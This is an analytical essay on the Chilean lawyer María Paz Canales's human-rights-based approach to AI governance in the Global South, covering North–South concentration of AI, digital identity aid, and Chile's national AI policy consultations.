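# María Paz Canales on AI governance from the Global South

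## Canales's work and the human rights standard behind it

María Paz Canales is a Chilean lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), especially how AI affects people's rights in Latin America and other poorer parts of the world. She studied law at the University of Chile and has a master's degree in law and technology from the University of California, Berkeley. She previously worked in private practice and academia on telecommunications, competition, data protection and intellectual property.

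In 2005 Canales helped found Derechos Digitales, a Chilean non-profit that defends human rights in the digital environment across Latin America. According to WHO's short biography, *Maria Paz Canales*, she was its executive director from 2017 to 2021 and afterwards its global policy advisor. She then moved to Global Partners Digital, which works worldwide for human rights in digital policy. Its staff page, *Maria Paz Canales*, lists her as Head of Policy and Advocacy.

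Canales has also worked inside official bodies. From 2019 to 2021 she sat on the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy. In September 2026 she was a member, in a supporting role, of the UK delegation to a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. She also joined the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health, which dates from September 2019, according to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*. ITU (2022) lists her among the group's experts, from Derechos Digitales.

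Canales argues that companies and governments of the Global North control most of the AI that the rest of the world uses, and most of the rules for it. In her account, Latin American governments, anxious to keep up, publish national AI strategies (documents that set goals and actions for developing, using and regulating AI) and buy systems before asking what needs they would serve, and the people who already have the least are the most exposed to the harm. She wants governments to test systems against human rights before adopting them. She also wants civil society from the Global South, meaning non-profit groups outside government such as rights groups and community associations, to help write the rules. A process that includes civil society alongside governments, companies, technical experts and academics is called multistakeholder. Civil society's participation is usually called meaningful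 only if it comes early enough, and with enough information and resources, to change the result.

In her 2023 essay *Re-Balancing Power to Ensure Digital Rights in the Global South*, Canales uses "Global South" to mean people and institutions from less developed countries, most of them in the southern hemisphere, and "Global North" to mean those from richer countries. Her other basic term, "automated decision-making system", covers software that makes or assists decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. She chose this broad term in 2020 because most of what governments in the region then announced as AI was simpler automation, and its effects on society deserved scrutiny whatever it was called.

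Two of her fellow panelists at a Brazilian Senate seminar in 2022 gave further reasons for using the wide term (official transcript, Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt pointed out that even a spreadsheet can discriminate if it is used in decisions about insurance or benefits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined two systems that reach identical decisions in every case, though only one uses AI methods. A law based on methods would regulate only that one.

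### Why ethics is not enough

Canales states her standard most fully in a chapter she wrote alone for a March 2020 Derechos Digitales publication. At the time, experts in Latin America and elsewhere were calling for the ethical treatment of data as the way to manage the risks of AI. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?*, Canales (2020) accepted ethics as "a starting point" but said it was not enough.

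Canales starts with systems that already affected people's rights. She cites Alerta Niñez in Chile, which affected access to social protection, Prometea in Argentina, which was used in judicial disputes, and Prisma in Colombia, which affected the liberty of people facing criminal prosecution. All three were used on people in vulnerable situations who had no real power to refuse. If such a system is opaque, the people it affects cannot appeal against its decisions or claim compensation, and it deepens the injustice that made them vulnerable. States have already committed, in their constitutions and in treaties, to protect these rights, and a code of ethics does not fulfil that obligation.

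Canales also doubts that there is a single ethics to apply. In the 2020 chapter she cites Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who in 2019 reported more than 80 sets of AI principles, guidelines or technical standards around the world. Transparency, justice, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy recurred across these documents, but with different interpretations. At the Brazilian seminar she said that ethical requirements vary with where an instrument is written and so give legislators little practical guidance.

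This second point is weaker, because judges and governments also disagree about what rights mean, and five recurring principles show a fair amount of agreement. Human rights law has a procedure for settling disagreements and someone with authority to apply it, which ethical codes mostly lack. In the 2023 essay, Canales names the procedure, a test of legality, necessity and proportionality. If a state used a system to screen applicants for a welfare benefit, a court would first ask whether a law authorises the screening. It would then ask whether the state needs the screening to reach a legitimate aim or could use something less intrusive, and finally whether the harm to applicants outweighs the gain. An applicant who wins on any of these points has a legal claim against the state, which a breach of an ethical principle alone would not provide.

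### What data protection law leaves out

Governments, engineers and journalists often asked Canales whether data protection law would be enough. In 2020 she said it would not, and gave two reasons, of which one has held up better than the other.

In March 2020, Bolivia and Ecuador had no data protection framework, and Brazil and Paraguay had no independent authority to apply theirs. The Colombian authority could not properly supervise public bodies, and the Chilean one could not supervise private ones. The laws that existed at that time did not cover algorithmic transparency, auditing or the right to human intervention. Some of this has since changed. By May 2024 the Chilean government was planning a data protection agency with the power to impose sanctions under its AI bill, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024) reported.

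Better data protection law can also cover more of AI than the laws Canales described. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs the research centre GobLab at Adolfo Ibáñez University, urged Chilean deputies in October 2023 to put data protection reform first. Her slides, *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile* (Hermosilla, 2023), listed what the reform would introduce: a duty to disclose automated decisions, a right to object to them, a right to an explanation, and compulsory impact assessments in several cases.

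The other reason applies however strong a country's law is. Data protection law mainly gives individuals rights over information about themselves, while automated systems can harm whole groups. Suppose a city uses a model to decide where to send inspectors, and the model ranks the poor districts highest. Residents of those districts are then watched more closely than their neighbours, even if every record in the model is accurate and lawfully held and nobody's data rights have been violated. Canales had this kind of harm in mind when she wrote about groups that automated systems might discriminate against, monitor or censor en masse, and about economic, social and cultural rights that people exercise collectively. Much of this would fall outside the remit of even a strong data protection authority.

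### Conditions before adoption

Canales has used the standard to advise legislators at least twice. On 9 June 2022 she spoke by video to a commission of jurists that the Brazilian Senate had set up to help draft a replacement for three AI bills. Her slides, *Democracy and fundamental rights*, have the same title as the seminar's first panel.

Canales's later slides in Spanish, *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*, give no date or occasion, but the evidence points to the Chilean Chamber of Deputies in October 2023. She cites a UN resolution of July 2023 and principles that Global Partners Digital published that September. She also comments on a bill that would create an area of "digital sovereignty". Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023) describes a bill with this aim, which deputies filed in April 2023. The Chamber heard from about 100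 experts on this bill over eight months, according to a minister's slides from ICARE (2024), a Chilean business institute. Hermosilla's slides for the committee session of 16 October are on the same website as Canales's, and she probably spoke in the same round of hearings.

In Brazil, Canales asked what a country should find out before it puts AI to use. Who is in the data, and who is missing from it because they leave few digital traces? How many people have internet access and devices, and which groups have the skills to use them? In the Spanish slides these questions have hardened into five preconditions:

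- protection of personal data
- access to open data
- digital skills
- access to devices and connectivity
- officials with the technical and social knowledge to manage such systems

Canales claims that these policies do more than any statement of principle to determine whether AI is fair and how it affects democracy. This is clearest for skills. A law may require human oversight, but officials cannot oversee a system they do not understand, and citizens will not contest a decision if they do not know that a system made it.

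The claim is plausible, but neither set of slides compares countries to support it, and Canales sets no thresholds, such as how much connectivity is enough. Applied strictly, the claim would keep the poorest countries from using AI for a long time, even where it might help them. The Spanish heading also places the five elements before AI regulation. This makes better sense as a warning that an AI law will achieve little without them than as a call to delay the law. Canales cannot have meant to delay the protection she wants, since the same slides go on to say what the law should contain.

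Both presentations list the same nine things the law should cover. Canales explained most of them to the Brazilian jurists through an interpreter.

| Item | What Canales wants from it |
|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | A study of possible harm to rights that continues through the life of the system |
| Participatory design and ongoing assessment | A say for the people concerned, in public and private projects, partly because they can spot biases that designers miss |
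| Equity | Fair treatment, and also a fair share of the benefits |
| Transparency | Openness about the system and about how it came into being |
| Explainability | Explanations good enough to make human oversight work |
| Safety | Prevention of harm to fundamental rights |
| Liability | A clear answer to who is responsible for harm, taking account of who controls the risk and who profits |
| Redress | Compensation for people whom the system harms |
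| Independent oversight | A supervisor that can limit the damage in practice |

Equity is the least conventional item. Canales preferred the word to "non-discrimination" because it also covers who benefits. A system that treats every user alike could still fail her test if the people who supplied the data got nothing in return.

The list is about how to adopt AI, but Canales did not assume that governments should adopt it. On one Brazilian slide she quoted the phrase "guarantee of a progressive adoption of Artificial Intelligence" and objected that this "should not be considered as a goal by itself". In her view, governments should promote AI only where there is evidence that it benefits human development. She also objected to requiring human oversight "when necessary", wording that leaves open who decides when it is necessary. She wanted outright bans on uses that no safeguard could make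 compatible with human rights, and cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who in 2021 had called for such bans and for moratoriums on high-risk systems.

The assumption Canales was attacking, that AI will necessarily do good, persists. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the campaigning group Privacy International found WHO's guidance on AI for health thorough and said it attempted a human rights framework, but called for more to be done to challenge that assumption.

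Global Partners Digital has taken a similar position. The five principles that Canales presented in Spanish come from a text by Global Partners Digital (2023): ground policy in international human rights law, regulate according to risk, keep design open and inclusive, ensure transparency, and hold designers and deployers accountable. The first two are in tension, as the digital rights group TEDIC also notes in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*. Regulators who work by risk grade harms and accept some of them in exchange for benefits, whereas a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would be efficient. Bans are one way to combine the two, because they prohibit the worst uses regardless of their benefits. Global Partners Digital called for such bans in *Drawing the Line* (2026), published in July 2026 just before the first meeting of the Global Dialogue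 on AI Governance, a new UN forum for states and other stakeholders.

### How far human rights law reaches

Human rights law is general. The right to privacy, for example, does not specify what error rate is tolerable in a face-matching system or how long to keep the images. Canales told the Brazilian jurists that constitutions and treaties already supply the framework, and that an AI law is needed to spell out concrete ways of protecting the rights in it. Her nine items attempt to do this, but most would still need numbers, deadlines and a named authority before an official could apply them.

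Human rights standards are harder to apply to companies, which build much of the technology, because human rights treaties bind states. Courts can narrow this gap. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, told the same seminar that the court had been moving towards applying fundamental rights to very powerful private actors.

Canales relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard from 2011. Under the principles, states must protect rights, companies must respect them, and victims must have access to a remedy. In practice, respecting rights means due diligence, in which a company continually looks for harm its products may cause and deals with it. Derechos Digitales took part in the B-Tech Project, in which the UN human rights office works out what the principles mean for technology companies. In 2020, Canales wanted more Latin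 Americans involved in the project.

The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a state has written the duty into law. They share the defect that Canales found in ethics. She comes close to saying this in her 2023 essay, where she writes that neither public nor private bodies assess human rights impacts consistently, asks for ways to enforce the Guiding Principles, and calls the legitimacy of voluntary mechanisms probably the hardest problem in oversight. Her standard is therefore strongest against systems that a state runs, like the three in her 2020 chapter. Against a foreign supplier, it depends on a government that is willing and able to regulate, which she describes as scarce in the Global South.

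Human rights impact assessments can partly get around this problem, because legislators aren't the only people who can demand them. Development agencies and banks pay for many of the systems that poorer countries install. Canales proposed in 2020 that these funders also assess the effects on rights, and in the 2023 essay that they make an assessment a condition of their support. A lender can refuse to fund a digital identity scheme without an assessment even where national law doesn't require one. In June 2026 Global Partners Digital published a framework for assessing digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, that other services run on. Canales insists that the assessment process be public and include the people concerned, because an assessment that the supplier carries out alone and keeps secret would do little to protect them.

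Canales conceded in 2020 that the international human rights framework "is not enough to face social justice issues". She still thought it could be used to control technology if lawyers and governments gave its collective side, and economic and social rights, as much weight as individual liberties. Even if a system respects the privacy of everyone it affects, explains its decisions and compensates its victims, the profits and know-how can still go to a company on another continent.

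## How companies and governments of the Global North control AI

In *Re-Balancing Power to Ensure Digital Rights in the Global South*, Canales explains why the profits and know-how go abroad. She is the sole author of the essay, a chapter of *Democracy-Affirming Technologies* by Barker, Blázquez-Navarro and colleagues (2023), a volume from IE University in Spain. The volume's cover is dated July 2023, but the university's library gives the issue date as 27 June.

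The volume came out of a project led by IE University in partnership with the US State Department, with support from Microsoft. Canales was therefore criticising Northern governments and companies in a publication that a Northern government and a Northern company had helped produce. In the foreword, Irene Blázquez-Navarro concedes that the volume does not directly address generative AI. Canales mostly describes an older trade in online platforms, databases and systems for government.

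Canales starts from the premise that technology policy is an exercise of power. She examines how that power is exercised through trade in data and products, development aid, and the writing of rules.

### Data and products

People in the Global South produce much of the world's data when they use phones, platforms and public services, but most of the companies that collect it are Northern. These companies use the data to personalise products and choose what information people see, which gives them some influence over political views as well as purchases. Canales cites the organisation IT for Change, which argued that Southern societies had received neither fair economic benefits nor meaningful protection in return.

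Governments take part in this trade as customers. Suppose a health ministry buys software that decides which patients a clinic sees first. The supplier earns a fee and, if the contract lets it keep the records, can use them to improve the version it sells to the next country. The ministry gets a working system but is no better able to build or check one, so the supplier's lead grows with each sale. The country may also have no regulator who can ask what happened to the records.

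Canales relates this to the "AI gap", the divide between the people who can design AI and most citizens, who cannot see how it works. She draws on a 2017 article by Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, who named three challenges for governing AI: information asymmetry, the difficulty of agreeing on norms, and the choice of governance mechanisms. Information asymmetry arises because a few experts, most of them in the North, understand the basic technology while users and officials do not. An official who cannot evaluate a system has to rely on the seller's description of it. Canales concludes that spreading an understanding of AI should be a main aim of governing it.

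The gap affects even decisions that look technical. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that predicts tuberculosis. Its developers must decide whether it is worse to alarm a healthy patient or to miss a sick one, and they may know little about the clinics that will use it. Complaining afterwards is also hard, because multinationals tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and staff their regional offices for commercial work.

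Companies depend on Southern data more for some kinds of AI than for others. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, agrees with Canales that large firms take data from these countries without consent and do not share the gains. But Danish also cites an analysis that found that over 90 percent of AI training datasets came from Europe and North America and fewer than 4 percent from Africa. The problem with systems trained on such data is often that they lack data from the South. Anthony and colleagues report that when the Tanzanian government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, existing algorithms failed because they had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. The government and a group of researchers had to label local data and train a new algorithm. Canales's account of extraction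 fits best where a company gathers data through its own platform or a government contract.

Her remedies begin with much the same preconditions as her Spanish slides, plus data infrastructure and rules against discrimination. She also wants whoever controls a technology to engage with the communities it will affect, and she bases companies' duties on the UN Guiding Principles. She wants companies to stop treating the region as a place for experiments on people who have not given informed consent, but she does not want to drive them out. These measures would improve oversight, but none of them obliges a supplier to share revenue or know-how, even though much of her complaint is about who profits.

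### Development aid and digital identity

Foreign donors or lenders often pay for AI systems in the Global South. Canales argues that developed countries and their companies then set the priorities, even when their motives are altruistic. Civil society groups were concerned that aid programmes promoted and financed biometric identification, crime prediction, electronic voting, facial recognition and digital welfare. The programmes aimed to make states more efficient, but nobody had fully assessed the effects on rights. Companies are interested in these programmes because they open new markets.

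Canales's main example is Identification for Development (ID4D), a World Bank initiative that has promoted and funded digital identity systems around the world. She sets out the argument for such systems before criticising it. People who can prove who they are can deal with welfare offices, health services and businesses through a "single window", and their transactions help a digital economy grow. Such a system could be a serious benefit to someone with no identity papers.

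Canales takes her criticism from *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?*, which the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University published in 2022. The paper argues that the digital ID systems the Bank supports treat identity mainly as a means of doing business and handle questions of legal status badly. If a woman's birth was never recorded, for example, a fingerprint scan can confirm that she is the person who enrolled last year, but not that she is a citizen with a right to enrol. If clinics that used to accept a letter from a village leader start to demand the digital ID, she is worse off. The paper also warns of surveillance and of biometric exclusion, as when a scanner cannot read worn fingerprints, and says the promised benefits "have not been convincingly proven".

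The two arguments are partly about different people. Digital identity could most help people whom the state recognises but who lack documents, and could most harm those whose status is in doubt. Canales gives no figures for how many people gained or lost access to services in any country, so the size of the harm remains unknown. A digital identity system also need not involve AI, so the case is better evidence of how a funder can create demand for a technology by championing one model and paying governments to adopt it. But those governments still choose to sign, and she says little about their reasons beyond the hope of development.

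Canales wants funders to use their leverage to protect rights. Besides requiring a human rights impact assessment, they would make recipients set clear rules for using the technology, with independent control and accountability to citizens, even where national law requires less. Funders would choose suppliers partly for their commitment to human rights and disclose how companies influence funders' decisions. They would also evaluate the effects on women, gender-diverse people and other marginalised groups, and fit projects to the recipient country's plans for reducing poverty.

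A donor that withholds money until a government adopts safeguards is still deciding policy for a poorer country, even if its reasons are better. Canales reduces this control by letting recipients write the rules and by asking for wide participation. This approach works when the government is willing to adopt safeguards. Otherwise, the donor must impose them as a condition, fund the system without them or withdraw.

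### Rules made elsewhere

Canales writes that for years the companies that built the technologies also made the rules for using them, and usually wanted states to stay out. She calls Southern actors "doubly absent" from this process. They did not produce the technology, and they lacked the capacity or the will to regulate it, partly because they feared that regulation would hurt innovation and growth.

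When Northern governments began to regulate, their laws had effects far beyond their borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence of this kind. A company that must change a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. Other governments also model their laws on European ones and sometimes copy the wording. Canales expected the EU's new laws on digital markets, digital services and AI to have both effects.

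In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) observe that countries seeking to sell to Europe or receive European development funding tend to align their laws with Europe's. They see an advantage for states with few experts, which get a clear and respected template. But local firms risk having to pay for compliance before the country has much of an AI industry.

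A small state that borrows a law may gain protection that it could not have drafted for itself, and Canales wants people to have such protection. But the law is hard to enforce if it relies on specialist regulators and auditors that the country does not have. According to Cai and Guan, American influence works mainly through cloud platforms, technical standards and export controls on chips. This leaves governments less choice, because they can decline to copy a European law but cannot opt out of an American export ban on the chips they want to buy.

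### How concentrated AI is

Canales illustrates the concentration of AI but does not measure it. Among more recent sources, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models by country. Cai and Guan reproduce Stanford's figures for private investment.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
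|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by location of chips, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $46.4 billion | Cai and Guan |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |

The model count covers selected countries and comes from a list that researchers compile by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and number of citations. It could easily miss a small model for a local language. Still, companies produced more than 90 percent of the models on the list, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95.

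Ownership of AI computing power is at least as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. The best available measure for the poorest countries is a cruder count of secure internet servers of all kinds. The United States has 200 times as many of these servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Compute*.

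These figures support Canales's point about concentration, but they show AI concentrated in the United States and China rather than across the Global North. The 18 percent of computing power outside those two countries includes Europe and Japan as well as all of Africa and Latin America. Europe produced two of the notable models, and most of the Global North, like the Global South, is a customer for AI developed elsewhere.

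*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) contrasts the United States and China with the rest of the world. It cites research by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on who wrote the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Three-quarters of the more than 10,000 authors covered worked for employers in those two countries, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Europe's power lies mainly in its rules, so the part of the North that sells AI products is largely separate from the part that regulates them.

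### Differences within the South

The South is not one bloc either. Cai and Guan sort its states by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance:

- Most members of the African Union put development first.
- The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN balance the rules of larger powers against one another.
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates try to shape rules and technology of their own.
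- Pacific island and Caribbean states work mainly through regional and international bodies.

More than 95 percent of people are online in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, compared with about 41 percent in Nigeria and 32 percent in Rwanda. The two Gulf states would hardly count as "less developed countries", the phrase Canales uses in her definition.

Southern states also have different interests. The stronger ones may want competitive industries and influence over technical standards, while the weaker ones need infrastructure and finance. Cai and Guan therefore doubt that the South will form a third pole beside the large powers, and expect looser alliances on particular issues, such as affordable computing power. They also describe governments that combine a data protection law on the European model with American cloud services and Chinese infrastructure. These governments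 are making choices, though constrained ones, so "doubly absent" is too strong a description of them.

Canales allows for some of this. She asks international bodies for flexible principles because Southern legal systems and institutions differ, and she worries most about marginalised groups within each country. Anthony and colleagues go further with an example from the United States, the world leader in AI, where algorithms that the government used to support healthcare decisions cut the number of Black patients identified for care by more than half. People in a rich country can also have no say over a system and no one to complain to, though a rich country usually has more means of correcting this.

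### Chinese suppliers and open-weight models

Canales's essay does not mention China, which does not fit obviously into a division between North and South. Cai and Guan report that Huawei and Alibaba supply cloud computing across Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) adds India and the Gulf states to the suppliers that now give Southern governments new choices.

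A choice of suppliers gives buyers more bargaining power, but it does not end the dependence that Canales describes. A ministry that rents computing power from Huawei still relies on a foreign company. Cai and Guan, who otherwise praise China's role, acknowledge concerns about technological dependence and cross-border data. China's commercial influence is also still limited. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

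Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to her account. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to send citizens' records to the supplier or pay for each use. This breaks the loop in which every sale brings the supplier more data. Local developers can also adapt the models to languages that the large companies neglect.

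Cai and Guan list three limits of open weights. Developers seldom publish the training data, so a government cannot fully audit a model it has downloaded. Some licences restrict use, though the best-known restriction, in Meta's Llama licence, applies only above 700 million monthly users and would affect few ministries. Running and adapting a model also takes chips and skilled staff, which the poorest countries lack, so open weights help Brazil or India far more than Rwanda.

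Canales's account of how AI is controlled holds up better than her account of where that control lies. A public body is in a weak position when it buys a system it cannot inspect from a company its regulators cannot reach, whether the company is American or Chinese. Moving the computers to another country does not necessarily help. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value, which may leave those data centres subject to American law.

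Her emphasis on building regulatory capacity also has some economic support. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing power among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, and cheap electricity rarely makes a developing country a competitive exporter. Buyers' trust matters more, and it depends partly on stable regulation and enforced data rules. Governments that avoid regulating for fear of losing business may therefore lose some business as a result. But Lokshin also lists geopolitical alignment with the buyers as a condition, and data protection laws cannot create that.

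## How Latin American governments adopt AI, with Chile as the main case

In March 2020, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay were writing national AI strategies or starting to carry them out. Canales thought their governments were acting on a belief that automation would solve the problems of a very unequal region faster or better than other means. In her chapter arguing that ethics was not enough, she wanted governments to first say what a system was for.

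Canales sorts the possible aims into two groups, using public money more efficiently and securing people's rights. A benefits office that automates its checks for efficiency will count the wrong payments it has stopped, while one that wants everyone to get what they are entitled to will also count the families who qualify but never apply. The two aims are compatible, but in her view governments do not always consider them together. Once officials have settled the aim, they can compare the system with other measures and may find that it does more harm than good.

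Governments also called simpler automation "AI", either as a slogan or for convenience, but Canales worries more about the data than the label. Records from an unequal society reflect its inequality, and a system that learns from them carries it forward. If a public job service trains a model on past placements, and employers used to turn women down for better-paid posts, the model will tend to send women to worse-paid ones. An official without a model might do the same, and a model's bias is easier to measure. Canales partly allows for this by praising the A Plus Alliance, an initiative that aims to use algorithms to help correct the historical inequality women face. But she treats good data as a precondition for any such tool and does not say how good the data must be.

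Critics also accuse these governments of putting industry and national prestige ahead of social needs. Canales does not make that accusation in the 2020 chapter, though she gives some evidence for it. For example, Colombia's policy listed creating an AI market and attracting foreign talent among its principles.

### Who took part in writing the strategies

Canales compared how the five countries drafted their strategies and judged only Uruguay's process favourably. Between April and June 2019, the Uruguayan government consulted the public on general principles, analysed the replies, consulted again on the strategy itself and approved a final text. Companies of different sizes, academics, technical experts and civil society could comment.

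Mexico's one-month national survey in 2018 drew 1,585 people, half of them in the State of Mexico. Only 3 percent came from the social sector, against 92 percent from government, business and academia. Argentina set up working groups for each theme, but business and academia dominated the accompanying conferences. In Colombia, a digital transformation policy also became an AI strategy at a late stage, so most of the consultation had not been about AI.

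Canales argues that wide participation makes a strategy better as well as more democratic, because AI raises problems that no single profession understands. This is reasonable, but her comparison covers only how the strategies were written, so it does not show that Uruguay's was better than Mexico's.

A later Derechos Digitales study, *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), examined the process in more detail in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. All four had finished and published their strategies. The cover lists Canales as one of three authors, but the credits attribute the text to the other two, so the study is weaker evidence of her own views than the chapter.

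The researchers sent people who had taken part in each country a table with six criteria:

- accessibility and openness
- information and transparency
- diversity
- effectiveness of the consultation
- public engagement
- accountability for decisions

They added information from official websites and asked participants whether their comments had affected the final text. Then they placed the countries on a seven-level scale, which runs from contributing to a programme that others designed up to controlling decisions and resources. All four reached only the third level, "consultation", where people can comment but others make the decisions and don't have to use the comments.

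| Country | Participants in the written consultation | Comments | Largest group | Did the government explain its decisions on comments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 110 | 972 | Individuals, 62% | No |
| Chile | 209 | 209 | Individuals, 86% | No |
| Colombia (first draft of its ethical framework) | 31 | 309 | Private sector, 45% | It replied, but without proper reasons |
| Uruguay | 6 | 20 | Civil society, 73% | Yes |

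Some of these figures are doubtful. No number of civil society participants out of six comes to 73 percent, though eight out of eleven does. For Colombia, the authors elsewhere give 13 participants and 90 contributions. They also report in one place that Chilean participants thought the ministry had partly taken their comments into account, and in another that it had not.

The ratings also rest on very few people. Brazil's two informants disagreed about whether the consultation website was easy to use. The people thanked for their help include a former official of the agency that ran Uruguay's consultation and, for Chile, an employee of Derechos Digitales. Uruguay's consultation was rated well, unlike Chile's.

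The main finding is that outsiders took no part in the decisions in any of the four countries. No government announced a later round of dialogue to review its strategy, and none had a way to include marginalised groups or people far from the big cities. In Brazil, 57 of the 68 people who took part as individuals were men.

Whether "consultation" is too low a level of public participation is a political question. An elected government has reason to keep the final decision, and sharing it with everyone who commented would have given businesses a large say in Colombia, where they made about half the comments. A government's failure to explain what it did with the comments is harder to defend. Uruguay gave reasons, though it had only 20 comments to answer. Brazil could have grouped its 972 comments and answered each group.

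### Chile's first policy

In August 2019 the Chilean science minister appointed a committee of ten experts to help prepare a national AI policy. Canales acknowledged that most had strong academic and international records, but said the committee did not represent Chilean society. She also saw no plan for including other people's contributions in its work.

The government then planned to present the policy in April 2020 but did not do so until October 2021. In the meantime, the ministry opened up the process considerably. In the first half of 2020 there were 69 regional working groups, 70 groups self-organised by citizens and 15 online meetings. Hernández and colleagues report an official count of more than 8,000 participants. About 1,700 of them were in the two kinds of group, so the rest presumably attended the online meetings, where most people can do little more than listen. Civil society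 made up 36 percent of the self-organised groups.

A public consultation on the draft followed, from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. It drew 209 responses, while Chile's earlier consultation on cybersecurity drew 43 participants. The ministry said it wanted a highly participatory policy, and judging by the number of responses, it can reasonably claim to have achieved that. Canales's criticism of the committee was right when she made it, but it does not describe the whole process.

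Derechos Digitales took part in both stages and was unhappy with the second. It set out its objections in *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, a document from early 2021. Canales was executive director at the time, but nothing in the document shows who wrote it, and it lists two of her colleagues as contacts.

The organisation praised the ministry and its experts for their openness throughout, but criticised the new online form. In the first stage people had filled in a text document, whereas the form limited comments to 1,500 characters, about two or three paragraphs. People marked their agreement with principles and objectives on a scale, which offered no suitable answer for someone who wanted "inclusive AI" but rejected the draft's version of it. The form also gave no way to question how the policy was organised.

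Derechos Digitales also warned that such scales push people towards the middle answer. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because agreement on some topics reached 75 percent. One of the participants whom Hernández and colleagues consulted worried instead that leading questions had produced too much approval.

Derechos Digitales found that the draft did not properly diagnose how far Chile had already developed and applied AI. Without that diagnosis, the ministry could not identify the gaps its actions were supposed to fill, and its support for new AI projects seemed to come more from optimism about technology than from a need. The actions were also vague, and one "priority action" amounted to promoting multiple initiatives. Derechos Digitales wanted each action to have a responsible body and a deadline, as in Chile's open government plans.

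### Alerta Niñez

The best example of this optimism is Alerta Niñez, a state system meant to identify children at risk. The draft policy presented it as a successful use of AI in government. Derechos Digitales doubted that the system was AI at all, and said nobody could call it a success because there was no public evaluation.

An evaluation would have had to find out how many of the children the system flagged needed help, and how many children in danger it missed. It would also have had to compare the flagged families with similar families that social workers had found in the usual way. The system might be worth having if flagged families got help sooner, but perhaps not if they only got more visits from officials.

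If a system of this kind uses records from public clinics, schools and benefits offices, it will have less data on families who pay for private services. A poor household could then get a higher risk score than a rich one where a child is treated just as badly. An evaluation could check for this by comparing errors across income groups.

The lack of an evaluation also left Derechos Digitales unable to show that Alerta Niñez had harmed anyone. But the government was using the system on children and citing it as a model for others, so it was up to the government to produce the evidence.

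Alerta Niñez also shows the limits of debating AI strategies. Canales was citing it in March 2020, more than a year and a half before Chile had an AI policy. Even a fully inclusive consultation on that policy would have come too late for the families it affected. The human rights impact assessment she proposes would have helped them more, because it examines a particular system, ideally before anyone uses it.

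### What the later policies changed

The policy the government launched on 28 October 2021 addressed some of the criticism. Derechos Digitales had complained that the draft's general objective was about empowering the country and did not reflect the promise of a better life for its people. The final objective still puts Chile in the "global vanguard" of AI, but it ends by mentioning sustainable development and a better quality of life. The policy's first principle mentions respect for human rights.

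The ministry did not adopt Derechos Digitales' proposal to count the law as one of the "enabling factors", the things a country needs before it can use AI properly. The final policy lists talent, infrastructure and data under that heading and puts regulation in a separate part with ethics. Participants told Hernández and colleagues that the policy treated data protection superficially and technology mainly as a matter of economics and investment. Because the ministry gave no reasons for accepting or rejecting comments, nobody can tell whether the consultation led to the improvements.

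The government published an updated policy in January 2025. A presentation from that June, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), describes the policy's section on governance and ethics and an action plan with 177 initiatives involving 14 ministries. This is closer to the concrete plan that Derechos Digitales had asked for. The presentation also comes close to Canales's account of who controls AI, warning that a few companies and countries control development and that the region could come to depend on infrastructure, platforms and rules that others have defined. However, it diagnoses Chile's place in the world market rather than the domestic conditions left undiagnosed in 2021.

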